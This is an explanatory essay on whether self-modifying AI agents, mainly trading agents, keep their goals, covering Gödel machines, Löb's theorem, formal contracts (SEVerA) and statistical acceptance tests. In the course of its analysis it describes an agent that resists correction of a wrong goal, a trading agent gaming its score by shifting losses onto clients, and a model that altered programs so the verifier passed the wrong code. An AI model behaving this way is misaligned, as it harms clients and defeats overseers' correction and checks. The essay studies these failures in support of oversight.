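Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1 each quarter and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the agent's total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε = 0.01, the theorem limits its loss to 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2, however long it runs. The limit for an error of the same size in its beliefs is higher, about 1.65, but it also does not grow over time.

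Imperfect choice is different because of discounting. Let ε now be the largest shortfall, in total discounted utility, that the agent might accept when it chooses. A successor that will lose an amount δ at step t costs only γᵗ⁻¹δ in today's terms. The agent may accept that successor as long as γᵗ⁻¹δ is no more than ε, so the future loss can be as large as

ε/γᵗ⁻¹

until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), when the agent has lost everything it could have achieved. The possible loss grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, which is exponential growth.

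How fast the possible loss grows depends on how heavily the agent discounts the future. Suppose ε is 1% of the most the agent could achieve. With a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, the possible loss reaches about 10% after 22 quarters and 100% after 44, or 11 years. An agent with a factor of 0.5, which gives very little weight to anything more than a year away, could lose everything within seven quarters. With a factor of 0.99, the same loss would take about 115 years.

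Each of these losses is worth at most ε when discounted back to the start, so a firm that discounts the future at the same rate as its agent has little to worry about. The danger arises when the agent discounts the future more heavily than the firm does. Designers may have to build it that way because, as Tětek and colleagues note, optimising for the long term may take too much computation. A trading agent that judges edits to itself mainly by next quarter's returns could accept one that ruins it in three years.

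Tětek and colleagues give worst cases and say that not every such agent will do this badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody can correct it. The loss can grow because the agent's choice only has to be nearly optimal when the agent starts. A firm could also check each successor afresh. If every successor had to come within ε of the best achievable from its own starting date, the loss would never exceed ε, but the firm would need a check accurate enough to establish that each successor met this standard.

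### What the theorems give a firm

The realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, so it cannot improve its decisions by modifying itself. Firms, however, let agents modify themselves because the agents make poor decisions that a modification might improve. The theorem therefore shows that self-modification would not corrupt an agent that has no need of it, but the bounded-rationality result shows that it may corrupt agents that need to improve, such as those firms use.

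A realistic agent also keeps a wrong goal as firmly as a right one. The agent that raised its score from 4 to 6 did so by moving losing positions into clients' accounts, and its formula left out what this cost the firm. If the firm proposes to add that cost to the formula, the agent predicts that its successor would stop the practice and score 4 by the present formula, so it prefers to keep its present goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would resist correction, and that keeping a goal intact helps little if the goal was wrong from the start.

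A firm might design its agent to refine its utility function as it learns what clients value. If this changes the function the agent uses to judge the future, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because trying an unfamiliar strategy usually lowers expected profit, even though the firm might want the information.

An agent can also keep its goal and lose the ability to pursue it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes a conflict between the utility an agent uses to select its modifications and the conditions it needs for learning. One of those conditions is a limit on the range of patterns the agent's models can fit. An edit that widens this range may immediately raise the agent's utility by improving the fit to past data, but leave the agent unable to tell a real pattern from noise. For example,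 the trading agent could keep adding special rules until its backtest was nearly perfect. It would still aim at profit minus twice the risk, but its results on new data could be poor.

The most serious gap for firms in 2026 is that the theorems assume an explicit utility function, which language-model agents usually lack. Such an agent need not predict a successor's behaviour or score the prediction by the objective in its prompt. Training does not produce a utility function that a firm could inspect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning encodes an objective explicitly by assigning numerical rewards to an agent's actions. But it also says that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, which implies that no such theory exists yet.

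### Would markets make agents coherent?

Defenders of the view have a reply. They argue that an agent under enough pressure will come to behave as if it had a utility function, even if nobody wrote one. The mathematical basis is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It applies to an agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, though it may be indifferent between them.
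- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: its preference between two options does not change if both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion.

The choices of such an agent match those of an agent that maximises the expected value of some utility function.

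An agent that violates these conditions may lose money for nothing. Suppose a trading agent prefers fund A to B, B to C, and C to A. It holds A and pays $1,000 to exchange it for C, another $1,000 to exchange C for B, and another $1,000 to return to A. It is now $3,000 poorer and holds what it started with, a situation called a money pump. Omohundro argues that competitors have an incentive to find and exploit such weaknesses, so economic life pushes agents towards rational behaviour. He expects a self-improving agent to look for the weaknesses that competitors miss and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix.

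Critics doubt that this pressure is enough to make an agent adopt a utility function. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical review of Omohundro's paper, identifies as a key assumption that AI systems will re-express their goals as utility functions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that rational agents can have incomplete preferences and cites a decision rule by Petersen (2023) that protects such agents from money pumps.

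For example, suppose an agent prefers a plan that earns $10 million to an otherwise identical one that earns $9 million, but cannot rank either against a plan that keeps a valued client. It might swap the $10 million plan for the client plan, then the client plan for the $9 million one, and end up worse off. It can avoid this by remembering the plans it gave up and refusing any plan it ranks below one of them. This rule doesn't require the agent to decide how many dollars the client is worth.

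Coherence is also demanding. *Math for AI safety* considers it a serious drawback that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power, since the agent must compare an exponentially large number of possible futures. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Bales (2023) for the view that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can take a lot of resources and bring limited benefits. An agent might sensibly tolerate an inconsistency that costs it $3,000 a year if finding and removing it would cost more.

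Some defenders of this view make a weaker claim. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is a pressure towards such behavior. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) similarly concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that advanced AI need not be coherent.

The weaker claim is plausible for trading agents, which make many linked decisions, pay a cost for each trade and face rivals who profit from their mistakes. But an agent can become coherent without keeping the firm's goal. Suppose the agent's prompt sets its risk weight at 2, but a later paragraph praising bold positions leads it to use a weight of 1 on some days. It may then switch between safer and riskier strategies, paying trading costs each time. It can end this waste by settling on either weight, so the money-pump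 argument gives it no reason to choose the 2 that the firm asked for.

The pressure to be consistent is also weak when the agent loses nothing by being inconsistent. For example, an advisory agent might recommend a cheap fund to one client and an expensive fund to a similar client. No trader can make money from that inconsistency, and the firm may earn more because of it.

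## The view that only a proof is assurance enough

The theorem for realistic agents in the previous section protects a goal only if the agent foresees everything its successor will do. A real trading agent has to rely on something like a backtest, which tests the successor only on a sample of past prices. A stricter policy is to install a modification only after a computer has checked a mathematical proof that the successor has some required property. Suppose the firm caps any one stock at 15% of the portfolio. A backtest over five years can show that the agent would have kept to the cap on about 1,250 trading days. A proof could show that no input would make the agent exceed the cap, as long as the proof's assumptions are true.

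### The Gödel machine

The best-known design that works this way is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It starts with two programs that run side by side. One deals with the outside world, for example by placing trades, and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms, which are statements that the machine accepts without proof. Besides ordinary arithmetic and probability theory, they describe:

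- the hardware, including what each instruction does to the machine's memory
- the machine's own initial program, including the proof searcher
- how the environment may respond to the machine's actions
- the rewards and costs, and the utility function that combines them

A typical utility function is the expected sum of all rewards r from the present time t to the end of the machine's life at time T:

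u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The searcher looks for a piece of new code together with a proof of this inequality:

u(run the new code now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)

Once it finds such a proof, the machine runs the new code, which may rewrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

Because of the right-hand side, the machine can pass up an improvement to wait for a better one. Suppose a trading agent finds an edit that would raise its expected utility from 40 to 44. If further searching would lead to a rewrite worth 46, even after accounting for the delay, the inequality is false and the machine waits. Schmidhuber's main theorem is that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is worth more than waiting for a later alternative. He argues that this also covers later rewrites, because the value of switching includes everything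 the successor will do, including modifying itself again.

The Gödel machine can even replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old one. An agent that maximises P − 2R would have to prove that dropping the factor of two leads to a higher P − 2R, which will normally be false. Like Omohundro's agents, the machine protects its goal because it judges changes by that goal, but it must prove that a change is better rather than predict it.

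### Why nobody runs one

No practical system works like this, partly because the search would take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each program a share of the time equal to its prior probability. A program of 20 instructions, each chosen from 10 possible ones, has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. Even if that program needed only one step to write its proof, the searcher might take around 10²⁰ steps to find it, or over 3,000 years at a billion steps per second. The machine can replace the searcher with a faster one, but it must first use the slow one to find a proof that justifies the replacement.

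The axioms about the environment are another problem. To prove that a new strategy will earn more, a trading agent needs axioms about how prices behave. Schmidhuber points out that such axioms can include probabilities, so the machine does not need certainty about the future. But if they leave out market crashes, the agent can correctly prove from them that a reckless strategy is best.

The Gödel machine also has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing for a firm, because people routinely adopt useful changes on statistical evidence. Some later systems, such as the coding agents that Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, keep the name but replace the proof with measured performance.

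Some proofs would be easy. Schmidhuber's example is an edit that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher with negligible overhead. The machine can prove that this helps without calculating its utility. Proof seems well suited to edits like this, which let an agent make the same decisions faster, but poorly suited to edits that change its predictions about which shares will rise.

### Löb's theorem

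Schmidhuber's theorem covers the rewrites that the machine has proved useful, but it does not guarantee that proofs exist for the rewrites a firm would want. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found that such proofs are hard to get in one important case, where the successor will also act on proofs. They studied tiling agents, which approve successors with the same goal and way of deciding, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to the reference entry *tiling agents*, an agent in a purely logical setting can trust its successors if it can prove that their conclusions will be true.

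Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can use to check proofs. Suppose the trading agent places an order only if T proves that the order is safe, in the sense that it respects the firm's limits. The agent is considering a faster successor that will follow the same rule with the same T. It would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will place an order only if T proves that the order is safe.
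2. If T proves that an order is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore, every order the successor places will be safe.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. It has to prove the second step within T, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents this, even though the agent already relies on T for everything it does. Löb's theorem applies to any theory that contains basic arithmetic. If such a theory T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S.

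A consistent T can therefore prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if it already proves S. For example, S might be "buying 10,000 shares of this company on 12 March is safe". To use the second step for this order, the agent must already be able to prove that the order is safe. It would need such a proof for every order the successor might place, so it would in effect have to do the successor's work in advance.

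The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S is true". The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that T proves L.
2. T can check its own proofs, so T also proves that T proves L.
3. L states that S follows from this, so T proves S.
4. By the starting assumption, S is then true.
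5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if T proves L, then S is true. This is what L states, so T has now proved L.
6. Since T proves L, it can check that it does, and S follows.

The argument holds for any statement S. If T proved that everything it proves is true, it would prove every statement. It would prove both that an order is safe and that the same order is unsafe, so a proof of safety in T would give no assurance.

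### Reasoning about a successor that cannot be simulated

Fallenstein and Soares (2015) argue in *Vingean Reflection* that avoiding the problem by checking every action of the successor in advance would defeat the purpose. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms, for instance from the fact that the successor acts only on proofs. They call this Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

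The agents in Hibbard's and Everitt's theorems never face this difficulty because they can calculate what any successor would do in any situation. Fallenstein and Soares criticise the usual model of expected-utility maximisation for assuming this ability. They also think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they study proofs as the best available model of reasoning in general terms.

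The difficulty arises even without superhuman intelligence. A trading agent cannot list the orders that next quarter's version will place, even if the two are equally capable, because those orders will depend on prices nobody has seen yet.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way around Löb's theorem is to have each version of an agent approve a successor that uses a slightly weaker theory than its own. Call the basic theory T₀. Adding the statement that whatever T₀ proves is true gives T₁, adding the same statement about T₁ gives T₂, and so on. None of these theories proves its own soundness. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, but that last agent can't approve a successor in this way. An agent that started at T₂₀₀ and modified itself every five trading days would reach T₀ after about four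 years.

The loss of proving power hardly matters, since even T₀ could be strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. The firm could also have people approve a new version that starts again at T₂₀₀. The limit may be only an inconvenience for a firm with human reviewers, but it rules out an agent that improves itself indefinitely without them.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a method called parametric polymorphism, in which every version of the agent uses the same theory. The theory contains an unspecified whole number κ and a rule that, if κ is greater than zero, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. The agent tries to prove that the limits will hold for κ more steps, and it can trust its successor for κ − 1 steps. The theory never gets weaker, but the guarantee covers only a finite, unspecified number of steps, so the agent cannot use this method to prove that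 its successors will respect the limits forever.

A method that let every version fully trust the next could fail in a different way, which Fallenstein and Soares discuss as the procrastination paradox. Suppose the firm tells its agent to close a dangerous position but sets no deadline. The agent proves that its successor will close it, so it leaves the position open. Each successor reasons the same way about the next, and the position stays open forever. The countdown in parametric polymorphism prevents this because each delay uses up a step.

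Another response is to give up certainty. Löb's theorem restricts what an agent can prove, but an agent can be 99.9% confident in its successor's reasoning without claiming a proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts that Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. However, the risk of losing the goal grows with each modification. If each one independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that it survives 50 modifications is 95%. After 500, or about ten years of weekly edits, the chance is 61%.

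The agent also needs a sound way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it has not yet had time to prove. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, treats these probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The probabilities become reliable in the long run, including those for claims about the system's own later probabilities. But Demski and colleagues note that the early probabilities can be almost anything, because the system has not yet had time to compute better ones. A firm that had to approve a modification this week could not tell from the theory whether the probabilities were reliable yet.

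### Recent work on tiling agents

Theorists have continued to work on the problem using both logic and probability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when used to describe agents that reason about themselves. These logics underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency. A method for approving successors would need to start from a consistent description of such agents.

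Demski and colleagues take a probabilistic approach, proving theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. They say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it has no motive to change it. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before seeing their present situation. This removes one of Omohundro's exceptions, in which an agent gains by modifying itself so that it will retaliate against rivals. An updateless agent would carry out a worthwhile threat without that modification.

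One theorem covers an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation at once. It assumes that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how the agent arrives at it. For any plan that includes self-modification, some plan without it then produces the same behaviour and the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already planned everything never has to trust a later version of itself.

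Another theorem covers an agent that makes one decision at a time. The agent knows it will follow the same decision rule later, but not which actions the rule will select. This is closer to Vingean reflection, but the theorem relies on strong assumptions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot lead to further modifications. An edit to a trading agent's prompt, by contrast, can affect every later decision. The agent must also estimate the value of its future best choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present the results as sketches and say such theorems are far from offering much practical advice.

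A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption about future choices. If the agent's estimates fall short by up to ε, it may prefer to modify itself, but the strength of that preference is at most ε. Under further conditions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns over many rounds. A firm could still suffer one expensive mistake early on, because this result covers only the average.

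Some researchers now find probabilistic approaches more promising. In the discussion under *seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling research, one participant reports losing interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

### Formal contracts for language-model agents

The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent has to vouch for a successor that relies on the same theory. A firm can avoid it by keeping the proof checker outside the agent and applying it to every new version. No version then has to prove that the checker is reliable, because the firm trusts it without proof, much as mathematicians trust their axioms. This works only while the agent cannot modify the checker. Pu and colleagues warn that changes to the mechanism of improvement may invalidate earlier verification.

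Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, describe a system that builds agents in this way. The user writes a formal contract with two parts. The precondition, Φ, states which inputs are valid, and the postcondition, Ψ, states what must be true of the output. SEVerA looks for a program f that earns the highest average reward on a set of training examples, subject to this condition:

for every input x, if Φ(x) is true, then Ψ(x, f(x)) is true

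A language model proposes the parts of the agent and writes the program in a version of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets the contract. If the proof fails, the verifier reports which parts it could not verify, and the model tries again. Programs that pass can go on to a learning stage, which adjusts the weights of the agent's models to earn more reward.

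Nobody can yet prove what a large language model will output, so SEVerA puts a guard around each call to one:

1. The guard asks the model for an output.
2. Ordinary code checks the output against a contract for that call.
3. If the output fails, the guard tells the model which conditions it broke and asks again, up to a fixed number of attempts (five in the experiments).
4. If every attempt fails, the guard uses a fallback, a simple program without a model that the verifier has already proved to meet the contract.

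Every output therefore meets the contract, whatever the model's weights are. In the trading example, a new paragraph praising bold positions might change which orders the model proposes, but the guard would still block any order that broke the contract.

Whether a fallback is valid depends on the wording of the contract. If the contract forbids any order that raises a holding above 15% of the portfolio, "place no order" is a valid fallback. If it instead forbids any holding above 15%, the verifier should reject that fallback, because a rise in a share's price can push the holding past 15% without any trade. A valid fallback would have to sell shares, perhaps at a bad moment.

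### What the tests of SEVerA found

Banerjee and colleagues tested the system on four kinds of task, none of them in finance. In one, the agent had to add notes to Dafny programs so that the verifier could prove them correct, and the contract prohibited any other change to the program. In another, the agent handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop or an airline, and the contract required each action to comply with company policy. For these tasks, they compared the full system with a version that searched for agents without contracts:

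| Test | Violations without contracts | Success without contracts | Success with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program proofs (HumanEvalDafny) | 5.1% | 84.8% | 97.0% |
| Program proofs (DafnyBench) | 7.9% | 79.2% | 89.1% |
| Customer service, shop | 10.3% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| Customer service, airline | 25.5% | 44.7% | 52.6% |

No violations occurred in any test with contracts, as the theory predicts. The higher success rates are more surprising, because one might expect a restriction to reduce performance. Banerjee and colleagues credit the contracts with ruling out shortcuts, so that the search concentrates on better programs. But only the full system included the contract in the planning model's input, so some of the gain may come from better instructions. The airline test also had only about 40 tasks, so the improvement there amounts to about three tasks.

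The result most relevant to self-modification comes from a test in which an agent turned school mathematics problems into formulas. Further training of the model's weights raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%, and there were still no violations. The remaining task was to recover formulas from noisy data while respecting known bounds. SEVerA found a verified program in 33 of 35 cases, while two other methods broke the bounds in 31% to 63% of cases.

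These experiments allowed up to ten rounds of search before the test, so they do not show how an agent would develop over years of modification. The contracts should still hold after any number of rounds, as long as every new version goes through the verifier.

An agent can meet its contract and still be bad at its job. In the airline test the agent never broke a policy, but it failed nearly half of the tasks, and it had to use the fallback in 21.6% of cases. The contracts also don't limit computing use, such as the number of calls to a model.

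The proofs assume that the trusted parts of the system work as described, including the functions that check policies and the tool that translates Dafny into Python. Knight's Power Peg code, for example, relied on a counter that Knight had moved elsewhere. If a proof had assumed that the counter worked, the program would have passed as safe and still kept sending orders.

### Limits are easier to prove than aims

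SEVerA guarantees that the agent meets its contract and treats everything else the firm wants as a reward to be maximised. For a trading agent, the reward would be a proxy such as a backtest score. The agent's goal could therefore change a lot between versions even if every version met the same contract. A contract could rule out transfers of losing positions into clients' accounts, as in the earlier example, but only if someone had thought of them.

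Banerjee and colleagues prove that some program that complies with the contract earns at least as much reward as the unguarded model if a fallback exists, the contract is simple enough to check on each output, and an output that breaks the contract always scores less than one that meets it. The transfer of losing positions violates the last condition, because it raised the score from 4 to 6. A contract is most useful to the firm in such cases, but it will also lower the measured score.

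### The objection from Rice's theorem

A sceptic might object that proving things about programs is impossible in general. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a trading agent will ever break its position limit. Take any program Q and build an agent that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, places an order that breaks the limit. This agent breaks the limit exactly when Q finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

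A firm can still verify particular programs despite Rice's theorem. It can require a proof for every modification and reject any without one, including some that are safe. SEVerA writes agents in a restricted language and rejects any program that the verifier can't prove within a time limit. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime.

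A firm that accepts only proof will reject safe and useful modifications that nobody can prove safe in time. It may lose few of them if the proof has to cover only position limits, because a guard can check each order as it comes. It would lose many more if it demanded a proof that each edit improves the agent's judgement of companies, since hardly any edit would pass.

### What cheaper proofs change

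Proofs used to be so expensive that firms reserved them for small, critical pieces of software, but that is changing quickly. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and produced many of the proofs in a form that a computer can check line by line. SEVerA's results on Dafny programs show similar progress with software. Firms can increasingly expect an AI to find a proof that a modification meets a formal requirement, if such a proof exists.

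Better provers do not remove the Löbian obstacle, because Löb's theorem applies to a theory no matter how anyone searches for proofs in it. They also do not supply the statement to be proved. Mathematicians agree on the precise statement of a famous conjecture long before anyone can prove it, but no precise statement exists of what a firm wants from its trading agent, for the same reasons that complete contracts are impossible.

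The Dafny tests show the risk of leaving the statement unsecured. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the original program in 8.1% of its attempts on HumanEvalDafny. Some of the altered programs passed the verifier. Their proofs were valid, but for a different program from the one the user had supplied. As a result, the verifier passed 76.8% of the outputs, but only 73.7% both passed and left the program intact.

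An AI could also help draft the formal statement, and people might find it practical to review, since they could read the 20 lines that state what is proved instead of a million-line proof. For a trading agent, those lines could say that no order exceeds a limit, that no position moves from the firm's account to a client's, and that no edit changes the stored risk weight. The last condition would keep the stored weight at 2, but it would not show that the language model still gives risk that weight when it decides what to buy.

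## The view that each change should pass a statistical test

Hardly any edit to an agent's judgement can be proved useful, so the usual alternative is to try each new version on a sample of tasks and install it if it does better than the current one by a wide enough margin. This leaves a small chance of error, whose size the firm can choose. A statistical test doesn't require an explicit utility function or a formal model of prices. Because it only compares results, it can cover a new paragraph of trading advice as easily as a change to the code.

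An edit can improve an agent's results on a sample of tasks by luck, and the more edits the agent proposes, the more likely it is that at least one will do so. An edit can also fix the tasks that prompted it but make the agent worse at others. Researchers have worked out how much evidence a firm needs to guard against both problems.

### A lower bound on the gain

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, consider an agent whose language model stays fixed while its harness changes. Each result earns a score between 0 and 1. (Trading losses have no natural floor, so a firm would have to choose one, and the test would treat all losses beyond it as equally bad.) They split the change in the expected score into two parts:

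change = L + (1 − Z) × (average change on the tasks the agent already handled)

Here Z is the current version's failure rate, and L is the contribution from failed tasks, which equals Z times the average gain on those tasks. A task that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails counts partly in each group.

The firm sets a limit, δ, on the average change in score on the tasks the agent already handled, counting rises and falls alike. In the worst case all of that change is loss, so

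gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

Suppose the trading agent fails at 20% of its tasks, and an edit raises its score on those by 0.15 on average. Then L is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. With δ at 0.02, the gain is at least 0.03 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.014. If the edit raised the score on failed tasks by only 0.08, L would be 0.016 and the guaranteed gain would be zero.

A small drop in the average score can come from a large loss on a few tasks. If market crashes make up 2% of the tasks the agent handles, a δ of 0.02 would allow its score to fall from 1 to 0 in every crash. Cai and colleagues offer a stricter condition that limits the average change over the worst-affected share of tasks, much as conditional value-at-risk averages the worst losses. But protecting a group that makes up 2% of tasks can take about 50 times as much data.

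### Allowing for measurement error

In practice the firm has only estimates of these quantities, from a set of validation tasks. Under the rule that Cai and colleagues propose, the estimate of L must reach a threshold τ, and the estimated change on handled tasks must not exceed δ. The following margin must also be positive:

Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D)

Ẑ is the estimated failure rate, and the three ε terms bound the errors in the estimates of L, of the failure rate, and of the change on handled tasks. The formula assumes that every error favoured the new version. The firm can therefore calculate in advance an upper limit on the chance of installing a change whose true gain is below Δ.

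In the same example, suppose τ is 0.03 and the three error bounds are equal. If each bound is 0.01, the margin is 0.03 − 0.01 − 0.81 × 0.03, or about −0.004, and the firm refuses the edit. If each is 0.004, the margin is 0.03 − 0.004 − 0.804 × 0.024, or about +0.007, and the edit can pass. The edit is the same in both cases, but the error bounds are smaller in the second because the firm has more data.

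Estimating the agent's failure rate alone to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 independent tasks, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Cai and colleagues use. Estimating it to within 0.004 takes about 115,000. An agent that makes one allocation each trading day would need about 74 years to collect the smaller sample. A firm could test the agent on many shares at once, but share prices tend to move together, so each extra share would add less information than an independent task.

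Cai and colleagues tried a related rule on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. They applied it to 96 outputs from each of three methods of generating edits, using 48 validation tasks in each of four settings. The rule accepted two of the 288 outputs. Further runs on separate tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of each method's outputs had met the target. One rejected edit raised the overall score on the separate tasks by at least 0.056, with 95% confidence. Its estimated contribution on the validation tasks had been 0.146, above the required 0.05, but with so few tasks the lower confidence limit was only 0.038.

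The target in that test was also loose. It allowed an average change of 0.5 on handled tasks, so by the gain bound, meeting it would guarantee an improvement only for an agent that failed more than 90% of the time. A stricter target would have required even more evidence.

### The performance ceiling

The better the current agent, the less an edit can add, but the rule always requires enough improvement to cover the full allowance for losses. Cai and colleagues show that their rule can accept nothing once the agent's expected score reaches

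1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε

where ε combines the evaluation errors. Suppose a task scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected score is 1 − Z. With δ at 0.02 and ε at 0.01, the agent reaches the ceiling when its failure rate falls to about 2.9%. With ε at 0.2, which is more realistic for a firm with little data, it gets stuck at a failure rate of about 22%. Better versions may exist, but the firm cannot certify them with this rule.

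Part of this ceiling is avoidable. The rule deducts the full allowance of 0.02 for every edit, even one that damaged nothing. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, measured-margin validation, which deducts the losses measured in testing plus an allowance for error. Under this rule, the edit that the firm refused when each error bound was 0.01 could pass. If its measured loss on handled tasks was only 0.002, the new margin is 0.03 − 0.01 − 0.81 × 0.012, or about +0.010.

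The growing need for evidence is harder to avoid. As the current score approaches 1, the remaining improvements get smaller and harder to tell from damage. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of test runs must grow at least in inverse proportion to the gap between the score and 1, whatever the testing procedure.

### Why repeated tests need an error budget

Suppose each test has a 1% chance of passing a change that does not help. If the agent proposes 100 such changes and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At one such change a week, the agent would reach 100 in about two years. A change passed by mistake would also have lasting effects, because later versions would build on it.

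A firm can use an error budget to limit the total chance of a mistake across its tests. If it wants at most a 5% chance of any mistake in 100 tests, it can allow each test 0.05%. The total is then at most 5% even if the tests are not independent, which matters because later proposals depend on earlier results. Cai and colleagues show that the guaranteed gains also add up under such a budget. If the agent adopts ten changes with margins of 0.007 each, its expected score has risen by at least 0.07, with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, cutting the allowed error per test from 1% to 0.05% takes only about 1.65 times as much data.

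Equal shares work only if the firm knows in advance how many tests it will run. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, remove this restriction with the Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's design with a statistical test. The agent first screens each change cheaply. Only a change that looks promising goes on to a confirmation test with fresh data, and only confirmation tests use up the budget. If the total budget is α, the kth confirmation test may have an error of at most

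α / (k(k + 1))

The first test gets half of the budget, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. The shares never add up to more than the whole budget, however many tests follow.

Each confirmation test works like a series of bets. It starts with an imaginary $1 and stakes 20% of the current total on the new version each time the two versions are compared. The total grows by 20% when the new version does better and shrinks by 20% when it does worse. If the new version is really no better, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. A test with an allowed error of 2.5% therefore accepts the change if the total reaches $40.

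The table shows how quickly the tests become demanding when α is 5%. The last two columns come from Wu and colleagues' calculation for a modest but real improvement, where the new version wins 55% of comparisons. Each test can use up to 512 comparisons.

| Confirmation test | Allowed error | Straight wins needed | Chance of accepting the improvement | Chance with the best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
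| 1st | 2.5% | 21 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 27 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 43 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 58 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

By the fortieth test, the agent would almost always reject this improvement. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence in each test is limited in a certain way, the agent will accept only a finite number of changes, though they cannot say when the last will come. A firm could start a new budget every year, but each guarantee would then cover only one year. If the years are independent, ten yearly budgets of 5% allow up to a 40% chance of at least one mistake.

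### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues originally reported that the method had certified improvements in image recognition and in a simulated moon landing. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, they no longer count those improvements as certified.

In one of the newer experiments, an agent adjusted the settings of a program that calculates areas under curves. When the agent relied on screening alone, it adopted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs. With confirmation tests, it adopted no harmful changes in any run, but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. Confirmation tests without a shared budget did equally well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for checking results on fresh data than for budgeting.

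A simulation with 40 rounds of proposed changes, repeated 2,000 times, shows the difference between the two more clearly. Tests with a 5% error each and no shared budget let through at least one useless or harmful change in 3.95% of runs. A shared budget reduced this to 0.15%, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were useless, harmless changes. It also led the agent to accept fewer useful changes, especially when the available improvements were small. When the best improvements were large, the agent accepted 5.03 useful changes per run with a budget and 5.36 without one. When they were small, it accepted 0.32 with a budget and 1.30 without, and the budget left it with about a quarter of the total improvement.

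The revised paper's only evidence from training a real model is one run on ImageNet-100, an image-recognition benchmark. The agent made two attempts; one passed the test and the other failed. None of this involves trading or language-model agents. The mathematics does not depend on the type of agent, but it is unclear whether a firm could run as many comparisons as the test requires.

### A cap on capacity

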